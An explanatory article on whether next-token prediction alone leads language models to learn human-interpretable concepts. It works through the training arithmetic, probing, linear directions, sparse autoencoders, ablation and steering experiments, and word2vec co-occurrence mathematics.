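# Whether next-token prediction alone yields human-interpretable concepts in neural networks

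## What does next-token prediction train a network to do?

Next-token prediction is the first and longest stage in the training of a large language model. The model receives the beginning of a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the piece that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because each word in a text is the correct continuation of the words before it.

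A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in these calculations, start out random and change during training. Developers choose the text and the training procedure, but they do not set the billions of weights, so they do not decide what the network computes to make its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of such networks, puts it this way: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

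Researchers who examine trained networks keep finding signals that match things people have names for. Barez and colleagues trace this back to studies from 2015 and 2016 of an older kind of language network. The researchers in those studies inspected the network's units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length, though nobody had labelled any of these in the training text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) ask in *I Predict Therefore I Am* whether next-token prediction is enough to learn human-interpretable concepts from data. A concept here is a property of text or of the world that a person can name and recognise, such as past tense or positive sentiment. Any answer has to start from what the task rewards, which takes fairly simple arithmetic to work out.

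### From text to a representation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "House" is usually one token, while a rare word such as "photolithography" is split into several. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens or more. The context, written x below, is the sequence of tokens before the one to be predicted.

A model that predicts one token at a time can assign a probability to any text, because the probability of a text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The model can also generate text by sampling a token from its predicted distribution, adding it to the context and repeating.

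Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. First the network looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token in the context. Then a series of layers adds to these vectors, each layer making two additions. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole layer in one line:

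new vector = old vector + attention term + feed-forward term

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for every token up to that point, then adds a weighted mixture of those tokens' transformed vectors to the vector at that position. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention can put a large weight on "keys" when it updates the vector at "cabinet", so that the plural subject affects whether the network predicts "are" or "is" next. Attention excludes later tokens because they include the one the network is being trained to predict.

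The feed-forward part contains the neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes the inner product of the current vector with a stored pattern (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the results) and passes it through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The network multiplies a second stored vector by that number and adds the result to the running sum. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for these values and call the entries of other vectors "units" or "dimensions", a distinction that matters when someone reports finding a neuron for a particular concept.

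The vector at a given position and layer is a representation of the text so far. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fairly typical recent family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the larger one has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120. The model makes its prediction from the vector that the last layer outputs at the last position, written f(x).

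### From a representation to a probability

The final step needs a second look-up table, which holds one output vector w(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. The score of a candidate token is the inner product of f(x) with that token's output vector, so a candidate scores high when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

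p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·w(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·w(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the context is "She poured the tea into the" and, unrealistically, the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Candidate | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Loss if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| pot | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
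| sink | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Only the differences between scores count. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

The last column shows the loss, which training is meant to reduce. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.41 if the next token is "cup" and 1.41 if it is "pot". The average over all positions in the training text is called the cross-entropy loss. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that every position contributes to this loss. A document of a thousand tokens therefore supplies about a thousand training examples at once.

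### What training changes

To lower the loss, training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each score. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives this slope as the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the one that occurred. When "cup" comes next, the slopes for "cup", "pot" and "sink" are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Changing f(x) to lower the loss then means adding 0.33 times the output vector of "cup" and subtracting 0.24 times that of "pot" and 0.09 times that of "sink". Training also moves the output vector of "cup" towards f(x) and the other two away from it.

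f(x) is the result of all the layers before it, so the procedure can't correct it directly. Instead, it passes the correction backwards and makes small changes to the weights that produced f(x). The task affects the middle of the network only through these changes. No one specifies what a representation at layer 15 should look like, and training changes it only insofar as this improves the predictions that later layers produce. Ettinger and colleagues report pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, which works out to about 1.4 million rounds of correction.

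Because similar contexts recur with different continuations, the corrections push the network towards predicting how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that after contexts like the one above, "cup" follows 50% of the time, "pot" 30% and "sink" 20%. The probabilities in the table then give an average loss of 1.11. The lowest possible average is 1.03, which only the true frequencies achieve. The gap of 0.08 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) uses the fact that minimising the prediction loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the true distribution, because the two differ only by a constant that the model cannot affect.

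Liu and colleagues assume that a model with enough data, a flexible enough architecture and successful optimisation converges to the true distribution. This assumption is standard in theoretical work, and although no real model quite meets it, it correctly describes the target of training. Given any context, a perfectly trained network would output how often each token follows it.

### What the loss leaves out

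The loss formula contains f(x), the output vectors and the identity of the next token, but no term for concepts, readability or truth.

Cross-entropy, the training loss, has no term for similarity of meaning. It "has no notion of the underlying geometry of the state space" (*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, 2026). If "cup" comes next and the model gave it a probability of 0.67, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.33 went to "mug" or to "carburettor". A network may well learn similar vectors for "cup" and "mug", but that would be because of how people use the two words.

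Many different sets of vectors give identical predictions, and some are easier to read than others. For example, if a representation has two numbers, one tracking tense and the other sentiment, rotating it by 45 degrees makes each number a mix of the two. If the output vectors are rotated by the same angle, every inner product stays the same, and so do the probabilities and the loss. Wang states the general result that token prediction alone usually determines only a class of equivalent representations, not a unique coordinate system. If the final representation does have one number per concept, the explanation must include something besides the value of the loss, such as the architecture or the way training updates the weights.

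Pretraining text consists only of examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a model can't learn an obscure person's birthday from patterns in other text. The research paper behind the post, which has the same title, shows that this kind of training would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were correct. A signal for truth inside a network would therefore have to arise indirectly, because distinguishing true statements from false ones happens to help predict text.

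Developers also add small technical terms to the loss. Olmo 3 uses one with a weight of 0.00001 to keep the total in the softmax formula from drifting, and this term is unrelated to meaning.

### Base models and chat models

A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. The chat assistants that most people use have also been through post-training, so they are poor evidence of what next-token prediction does alone.

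Olmo 3 shows the difference well because its developers published every stage. The base model comes out of three rounds of next-token prediction: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens that include long documents. Post-training then uses example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. The first step still resembles next-token prediction, on a specialised kind of text, but the other two optimise something else. If a researcher found a signal for "harmful request" in the finished assistant, it could have come from ordinary text or from the thousands of examples that showed the model how to answer, and the researcher could not tell which from the finished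 assistant alone. Comparison with the base model would help, but developers do not always release one. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a well-known model of similar size, has no public base version.

Even a base model may now be trained partly on text generated by post-trained models. In the midtraining mix of Olmo 3, about 8% of the tokens are worked-out chains of reasoning and another 6% are instructions with answers, which the developers included to prepare the model for post-training. Post-trained models generated much of this material. It makes up roughly a quarter of one percent of all the text Olmo 3 trains on, but it comes near the end. Olmo 3 Base still counts as a base model because its loss is plain next-token prediction, but the text it predicts is no longer only what people wrote for each other. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks themselves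 on text whose origin they know.

### Four claims to keep apart

When someone reports that a base model "has the concept of past tense", the report can mean four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the representation contains information about tense, so that some method, however elaborate, could recover it. This would be true even of a network that merely preserved its input, since the input contains the verb.

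A stronger claim is that the information has a readable form. For example, one direction in the representation might separate past from present tense, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) could find it. Or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features, might isolate tense without labels.

Neither shows that the network uses the information, meaning that changing the signal would change its predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image networks that count objects. At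 the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts with values from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there.

The final claim is that next-token prediction caused the signal. Testing this requires comparing the trained network with the same architecture at its random starting weights, or with a network trained on the same text for a different task. Probes and interventions on the finished network cannot establish the cause because both take the trained model as given. Without a comparison, the signal might be due to the text rather than the prediction task, since the people who wrote the text already had the concept of past tense.

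## What counts as a concept that humans can read?

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a signal inside a network readable. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) say that interpretability research is hard to scale partly because it lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation. Researchers use at least five standards: a simple classifier can recover the concept from the representation; the concept corresponds to a direction; a feature that a program found without labels has a short, accurate description; the network uses the signal; or the concept is one of the hidden factors that produced the text. A signal can meet one of these standards and fail another.

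*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes between searching a network for a human concept and taking the network apart to find out what its parts do. Positive sentiment is a useful example for both approaches because *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) examines it at length in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of base models.

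### Decoding a label

Tigges and colleagues generated short film reviews from a template with one adjective and one verb, either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). They recorded the representation at the adjective, written h below, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of review apart:

p(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·h))

The vector u holds the probe's weights, which training fits to the labelled examples. If u·h is 0, the probability is 0.5; if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. Many probes also add a constant to u·h. For a concept with more than two values, the probe computes one score per value and applies softmax. The probe's accuracy on words outside its training set shows how well it can recover sentiment.

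But the probe is also trained. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. To measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning, they invented control tasks. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word with one of 45 grammatical tags, using representations from an older language network called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag belongs to each word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

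| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. For sentiment, the equivalent control would label each adjective positive or negative at random. If a probe learned random labels, such as "delightful is negative", almost as easily as the true ones, its accuracy on the true ones would be weak evidence about the network.

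*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language, since the best model for them only memorises each word's tag. In real tagging "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't encode the random labels. Its probe, a prompted language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is probably best used to check suspiciously powerful probes, not to measure exactly what a network encodes.

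A probe can also pick up a concept that is correlated with the intended one, and random labels do not detect this problem. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of a collection in which French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for French could pick up gender as well. Similarly, if most of the positive reviews in a dataset were of comedies, a "sentiment" probe might partly detect comedy. It would still look selective because the representation does contain information about comedy.

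### A direction in the representation

The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They distinguish a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because one confirmed direction satisfies it, and failing to find a direction for one concept in one model doesn't rule out directions for other concepts or in other models.

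Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". They define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair for gender, as do "man" and "woman".

- Subspace: the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", and to that of every other such pair.
- Measurement: a linear probe can give the probability of the concept's value.
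- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the representation changes this concept and leaves the others alone.

The formula for next-token prediction connects the first two. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the softmax total, which leaves

ln [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = f(x)·(w(queen) − w(king)).

If the differences between output vectors are parallel for all gender pairs, a single direction predicts the odds within every pair, up to a scale that varies by pair.

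Changing a concept without affecting others can require a different direction from reading it. Suppose each representation has two numbers, the output vectors of sentiment pairs differ along (1, 0), and those of formality pairs differ along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to f(x) raises the scores for positive sentiment and formality by 1 each. Adding (1, −1) raises the sentiment score by 1 and leaves the formality score unchanged. The direction for reading sentiment and the direction for changing it alone are therefore 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues prove that the two coincide under a different inner product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Training leaves the geometry partly undetermined, so it does not single out this inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses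 that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

These proofs use the output vectors, so they apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, while much of the experimental evidence comes from the middle of the network. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes two limits of word pairs: a concept such as truthfulness has no matching pairs of tokens, and one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "good" and "bad" differ in sentiment, but in a sermon they also differ in moral judgement.

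For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues looked for a direction in the representations themselves rather than in output vectors. They used five methods, including a linear probe, the difference between the average positive and average negative representation, and a clustering method that used no sentiment labels. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, any two of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. Sentiment does well by this standard, at least for adjectives in short template sentences.

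### Features found without labels

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Inspecting neurons one by one avoids that limit, but many neurons respond in several unrelated contexts, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). This may be because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate those features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained one on a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's summary of the work reports that they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

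*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) sets out the calculation for a public collection of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders learn from the language model's representations h, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

1. The encoder computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The list z is much longer than h and has one entry per feature. The function σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so that most features are off.
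2. The decoder computes ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each feature has its own direction, and ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value in z, plus a constant.
3. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z). The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

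Suppose h = (3, 4), λ = 1, and the available feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could copy h exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with two active features and a loss of 2. It could also use 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with one active feature and a loss of 1. The second option has the lower loss, so if contexts like this one are common, training will favour a dictionary that has a direction for them. The same penalty can make the autoencoder ignore a faint component, even if the language model relies on it. For h = (3, 0.5), keeping both (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a loss of 2, while dropping (0, 1) gives an error of 0.25 and a total loss of 1.25.

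The loss rewards accurate copies made from few parts, but it doesn't measure whether a part means anything to a person, so someone has to check that afterwards. Usually a language model reads the texts where a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description. A second model then tests the description by using it to predict when the feature fires. In one test, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) calls fuzzing, the second model receives a description and five pieces of text with some words marked, and judges for each piece whether every marked word fits the description. If the description is "words for American football positions", "tight end" fits but "about" does not. A good description lets the model tell where the feature fired from where it didn't.

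Jørgensen and Hansen replace the written descriptions with topic tags that people had already given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They treat each feature as a probe whose label is unknown and search for the tag that matches it best. A match needs both precision (the feature fires almost only on posts with the tag) and recall (it fires on most of them). If a feature fires on 10 of 100 positive sentences and on nothing else, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 10%. Calling it "positive sentiment" would be misleading, since it may stand for something narrower, such as praise for an actor.

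Descriptions based on the strongest examples miss this kind of error, and they can also be wrong about weak activations. Tigges and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the sentiment of words in the top and bottom 0.1% of activations along their sentiment directions. Its labels agreed with the directions in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. But these extremes cover only two tokens in every thousand. Most words in the wide range between them were neutral, so a word with a moderately positive value was usually not mildly positive. The direction's value therefore does not measure sentiment for the great majority of tokens, although someone who saw only the extremes might reasonably call it a scale of sentiment.

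### Removing and adding a feature

Being able to read a signal does not show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues include use in their definition of a feature: a geometric structure in the representation that both predicts a concept and has a causal influence on behaviour related to it. Researchers test this by changing the representation during a run and comparing the outputs. If v is a direction of length 1, the two basic changes are

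ablation: h becomes h − (h·v)v

steering: h becomes h + cv.

Ablation removes the component of h along v, and steering adds a chosen multiple c of v to h. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can instead set one entry of z to a chosen value, decode the result, and add back the part of h that was missing from the autoencoder's original reconstruction.

Sentiment passes the ablation test in a base model. Tigges and colleagues took film-review sentences that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, with chance at 50%. Removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the network apparently gathers the sentiment of the preceding words there. The researchers could also steer the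 model with this direction. As they added larger negative multiples of it, the model's continuations of an enthusiastic review became more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

The direction that a probe finds may still give poor control over the network's behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers replaced the value along a direction with the value from a text of the opposite sentiment. With the probe's direction, this reversed the prediction for 86.4% of template reviews but only 16.8% of real ones. With a direction they had trained specifically to change the output, it reversed the prediction for 100% of template reviews and 53.5% of real ones. The researchers acknowledge that such training may push representations into states that never occur in normal use, in which case the edit shows what the network can be made to do rather than what it ordinarily does.

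Even ablation and steering can give conflicting results. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaged a model's representations of stories about nine emotional categories and took the direction along which the averages differed most. This direction separated positive from negative sentences fairly well. Removing it from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on sentiment classification from 87.6% to 50.5%, which is close to guessing, while removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points in any of the three models tested. Yet adding the direction steered sentiment only in models of the Llama and Mistral families, not in Qwen or Gemma. One possible reason, as in the two-number example above, is that reading a concept and changing it may need different directions. These models had been through post-training, so the results are evidence about the tests more than about next-token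 prediction.

Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers usually choose them by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned a probability of 0.349 to the continuation "Turkish". Ablating the feature with the highest association score hardly changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of ablations. Predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, were correct in 91% to 97%. This is partly because the probe read only the last position in the text, while the ablation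 also affected earlier ones. Guo and colleagues also prove that when an edit moves a representation in a direction in which it never varies across ordinary texts, observing the network on those texts cannot determine the edit's effect.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, rates steered text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. Its developers found that sparse autoencoders steered worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results from sparse-autoencoder features after improving the labels and tuning each feature's strength separately, though prompting the model still worked better. At least some of the earlier failures were evidently due to wrong labels or badly chosen strengths. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three features that could substitute for one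 another. Suppressing all three removed the content of recipes but left the grammar intact, so ablating only one could have wrongly suggested that the network didn't use it. The paper also warns that a label taken from the strongest examples may describe when a feature fires and not what it causes.

### A hidden cause of the text

Theoretical work defines concepts without mentioning the network at all. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat a concept as a latent variable, an unobserved factor with a fixed set of values that people can understand, such as tense, topic or sentiment. If z now stands for a full set of such values, the context x and the next token y have the joint probability

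p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z), where the sum runs over every possible z.

For a film review, z might include whether the writer liked the film, since that opinion influenced the earlier words and will influence the next one. Under this standard, a network has the concept of positive sentiment if its representation gives the posterior, the probability that the opinion was positive given the text so far. The posterior might be 0.6 after "The film was fine" and near 1 after "I have already bought tickets to see it again", although the second sentence has no positive adjective. Whether prediction must lead to such representations is a matter for mathematical proof, and the answer depends on strong assumptions.

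A signal can detect positive words well and still fail to track the opinion a sentence expresses. In "Oh great, another sequel", the word "great" is positive, but the opinion is probably not. Tigges and colleagues found that the signal shifts somewhat from the sentiment of words towards the sentiment of statements as text passes through a model's layers. They wrote 27 examples with negations, such as "You never fail", and measured the value along a sentiment direction at the negated word in the smallest GPT-2. Between the first and tenth layers, the value changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how they had found the direction. So although a list of results would label probes on both layers "sentiment", a probe on the first measures something closer to a word's dictionary meaning, while one on the tenth takes at least the nearby context into account.

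The latent-variable standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe the latent variables behind ordinary text. Researchers can check the posterior exactly only when they generated the text themselves. For real models, *Concept Component Analysis* evaluates its method against linear probes trained on counterfactual pairs of texts, so the evaluation again depends on labels that people chose.

### Which standard each side relies on

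The theoretical argument that next-token prediction yields concepts relies on the latent-variable standard, with linear directions as its observable consequence. Experiments have mostly used the other standards. Barez and colleagues cite successful probes, steering and sparse autoencoder features as support for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which they consider a useful approximation rather than a universal law. Sceptics tend to accept that information is present and readable, but ask for evidence that the network uses it, or for a comparison with an untrained network. Liu, Gao and colleagues, who argue for the latent-variable view, also criticise sparse autoencoders because, they say, there is no principled test of when a feature captures a concept.

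The approaches also differ in where human readability comes from. In a probing experiment, a person picks the label in advance, so any concept the probe finds is already readable, and the experiment cannot show whether most of what the network has learned is readable too. The latent-variable theory assumes that what produced the text is readable. Only the search for features without preset labels leaves open whether the parts of a network will make sense to people, so its results depend heavily on how strictly researchers score the descriptions of those parts.

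## Why would guessing the next word produce concepts?

Words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, an idea that goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in the 1950s. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup", "drink" and "breakfast", while "carburettor" rarely does. A network with a limited number of dimensions for each word can predict better by giving "tea" and "coffee" similar vectors, because most of what helps to predict the text around one also helps with the other.

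Researchers first worked out the mathematics for word2vec, a 2013 method much simpler than a language model. It gives each word the same vector in every sentence and learns only from which words occur within a few words of each other.

### The table behind word2vec

Word2vec trains on pairs of words. For each real pair of neighbours from the text, it also receives k pairs in which the second word is random. It computes the inner product of the first word's vector w and the second word's vector c, then converts the result into a probability that the pair is real, using the same formula as a linear probe.

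Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the inner products that make these guesses as good as possible. Suppose "ski" and "December" occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and k is 5. Training then includes four real pairs of these words for every five random ones. The best probability is 4/9, and the inner product that gives it is ln(4/5), or −0.22. In general, the best value is

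w·c = ln [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − ln k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It is 0 if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if they occur together more often, and negative if less often. For "ski" and "December" it is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Training therefore pushes the vectors to reproduce a large table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Rewriting a table as inner products of shorter lists is called factorisation. Levy and Goldberg used a Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table had about 36 billion cells. Two vectors of 1,000 numbers per word come to about 380 million numbers, roughly 1% of that. This is too few to copy the table, and the vectors can come close to it only because its rows resemble one another. The factorisation is still approximate, and with k = 1 the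 training objective ended 31.4% away from its best possible value when the vectors had 100 dimensions and 7.4% away when they had 1,000.

The table's eigenvectors determine what a short vector keeps. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, called the leading eigenvectors, account for most of the table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 result that word2vec learns the leading eigenvectors of a table very close to the PMI table. Each coordinate of a word's vector is that word's entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

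### A taxonomy from four words

In a simple example with two bird names and two tree names, each word has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its category and 0.2 with each word in the other category.

| | robin | owl | oak | pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| owl | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| oak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| pine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

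Multiplying the first row by the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The other rows give 1.1, −1.1 and −1.1, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.1. The full set is:

| Pattern (robin, owl, oak, pine) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | birds from trees |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | robin from owl |
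| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | oak from pine |

If each word's vector can have only two numbers, the best choice is to keep the first two patterns. "Robin" and "owl" then both get the vector (0.69, 0.52), and "oak" and "pine" both get (0.69, −0.52). The inner product across the branches is 0.2, as in the table. Within a branch it is 0.75, halfway between the two table values it approximates, 1 and 0.5. The vectors no longer distinguish a robin from an owl, but their second coordinate separates birds from trees, although the table contains no such categories.

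In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) show that real taxonomies behave in much the same way. They used WordNet, a database that links English words by "is-a" relations (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal), and measured the distance between two words by counting the links between them. On average, words that are further apart in WordNet co-occur less. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". The decline is roughly exponential. On the curve they fitted, each additional link lowers the co-occurrence measure by about 71%.

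They then assume that co-occurrence is positive and depends only on this distance, and prove that each eigenvector describes either the levels of the tree or a single split. If a pattern is positive on one of a node's two matching branches and negative on the other, any word outside that part of the tree is equally far from the corresponding words in both branches, so their contributions cancel. The leading eigenvalue of a split high in the tree is at least as large as that of a lower split, like the 1.1 and 0.5 above, so as vectors get longer, they pick up broad distinctions before finer ones.

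The proof is for perfectly regular trees. WordNet as a whole is not regular, so Nava and Wyart tested the result on regular pieces of it. They sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by their curve with those of word2vec vectors. The two agreed far better than they did when the words were randomly shuffled. This held for organisms, for words about cognition and across the other starting words. In one example with organisms, the second eigenvector separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

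The output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, passed the same test. This is a correlation, since Nava and Wyart did not retrain Gemma on text with different statistics, but it weakens another explanation. In 2025 Park and three co-authors reported that the step from a general concept to a specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is roughly at right angles to the vector for the general concept. Their explanation was that this arrangement lets an edit change the kind of animal without changing whether the text is about an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from their co-occurrence curve without using a language model, so the angles alone are not evidence that a network has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

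Output vectors are the same in every context, and Nava and Wyart excluded words with several meanings from their candidates. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked instead at the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. They fitted linear maps between the representations of an item and its category, then tested them on held-out parts of the hierarchy. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Among facts the models already knew, the maps identified the right category in 53% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and subject. The researchers also edited the representations, for example to make a model complete "Paris is part of" with "Germany". These edits worked in 12% to 75% of cases, and in at most 19% for research topics. The hierarchy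 is present beyond the output vectors, but in some subjects the directions the researchers found give little control over the prediction.

### Attributes and parallelograms

Gender, number and tense cut across one another, so they do not form a taxonomy. The best-known finding about word2vec, which concerns attributes of this kind, is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to "queen", so the four vectors roughly form a parallelogram.

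Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this by treating a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, each of which independently multiplies the rate at which the word appears near other words. Suppose royalty triples the rate at which a word appears near "gown", and femininity quadruples it. The rates for "man", "king", "woman" and "queen" are then in the proportions 1, 3, 4 and 12. The difference between "man" and "king" is 2, while the difference between "woman" and "queen" is 8. If we take logarithms of the rates, both differences become ln 3, or about 1.10. The two differences also match for every other neighbouring word, so the full list of log rates for "king" differs from the list for "man" exactly as the list for "queen" differs from the list for "woman".

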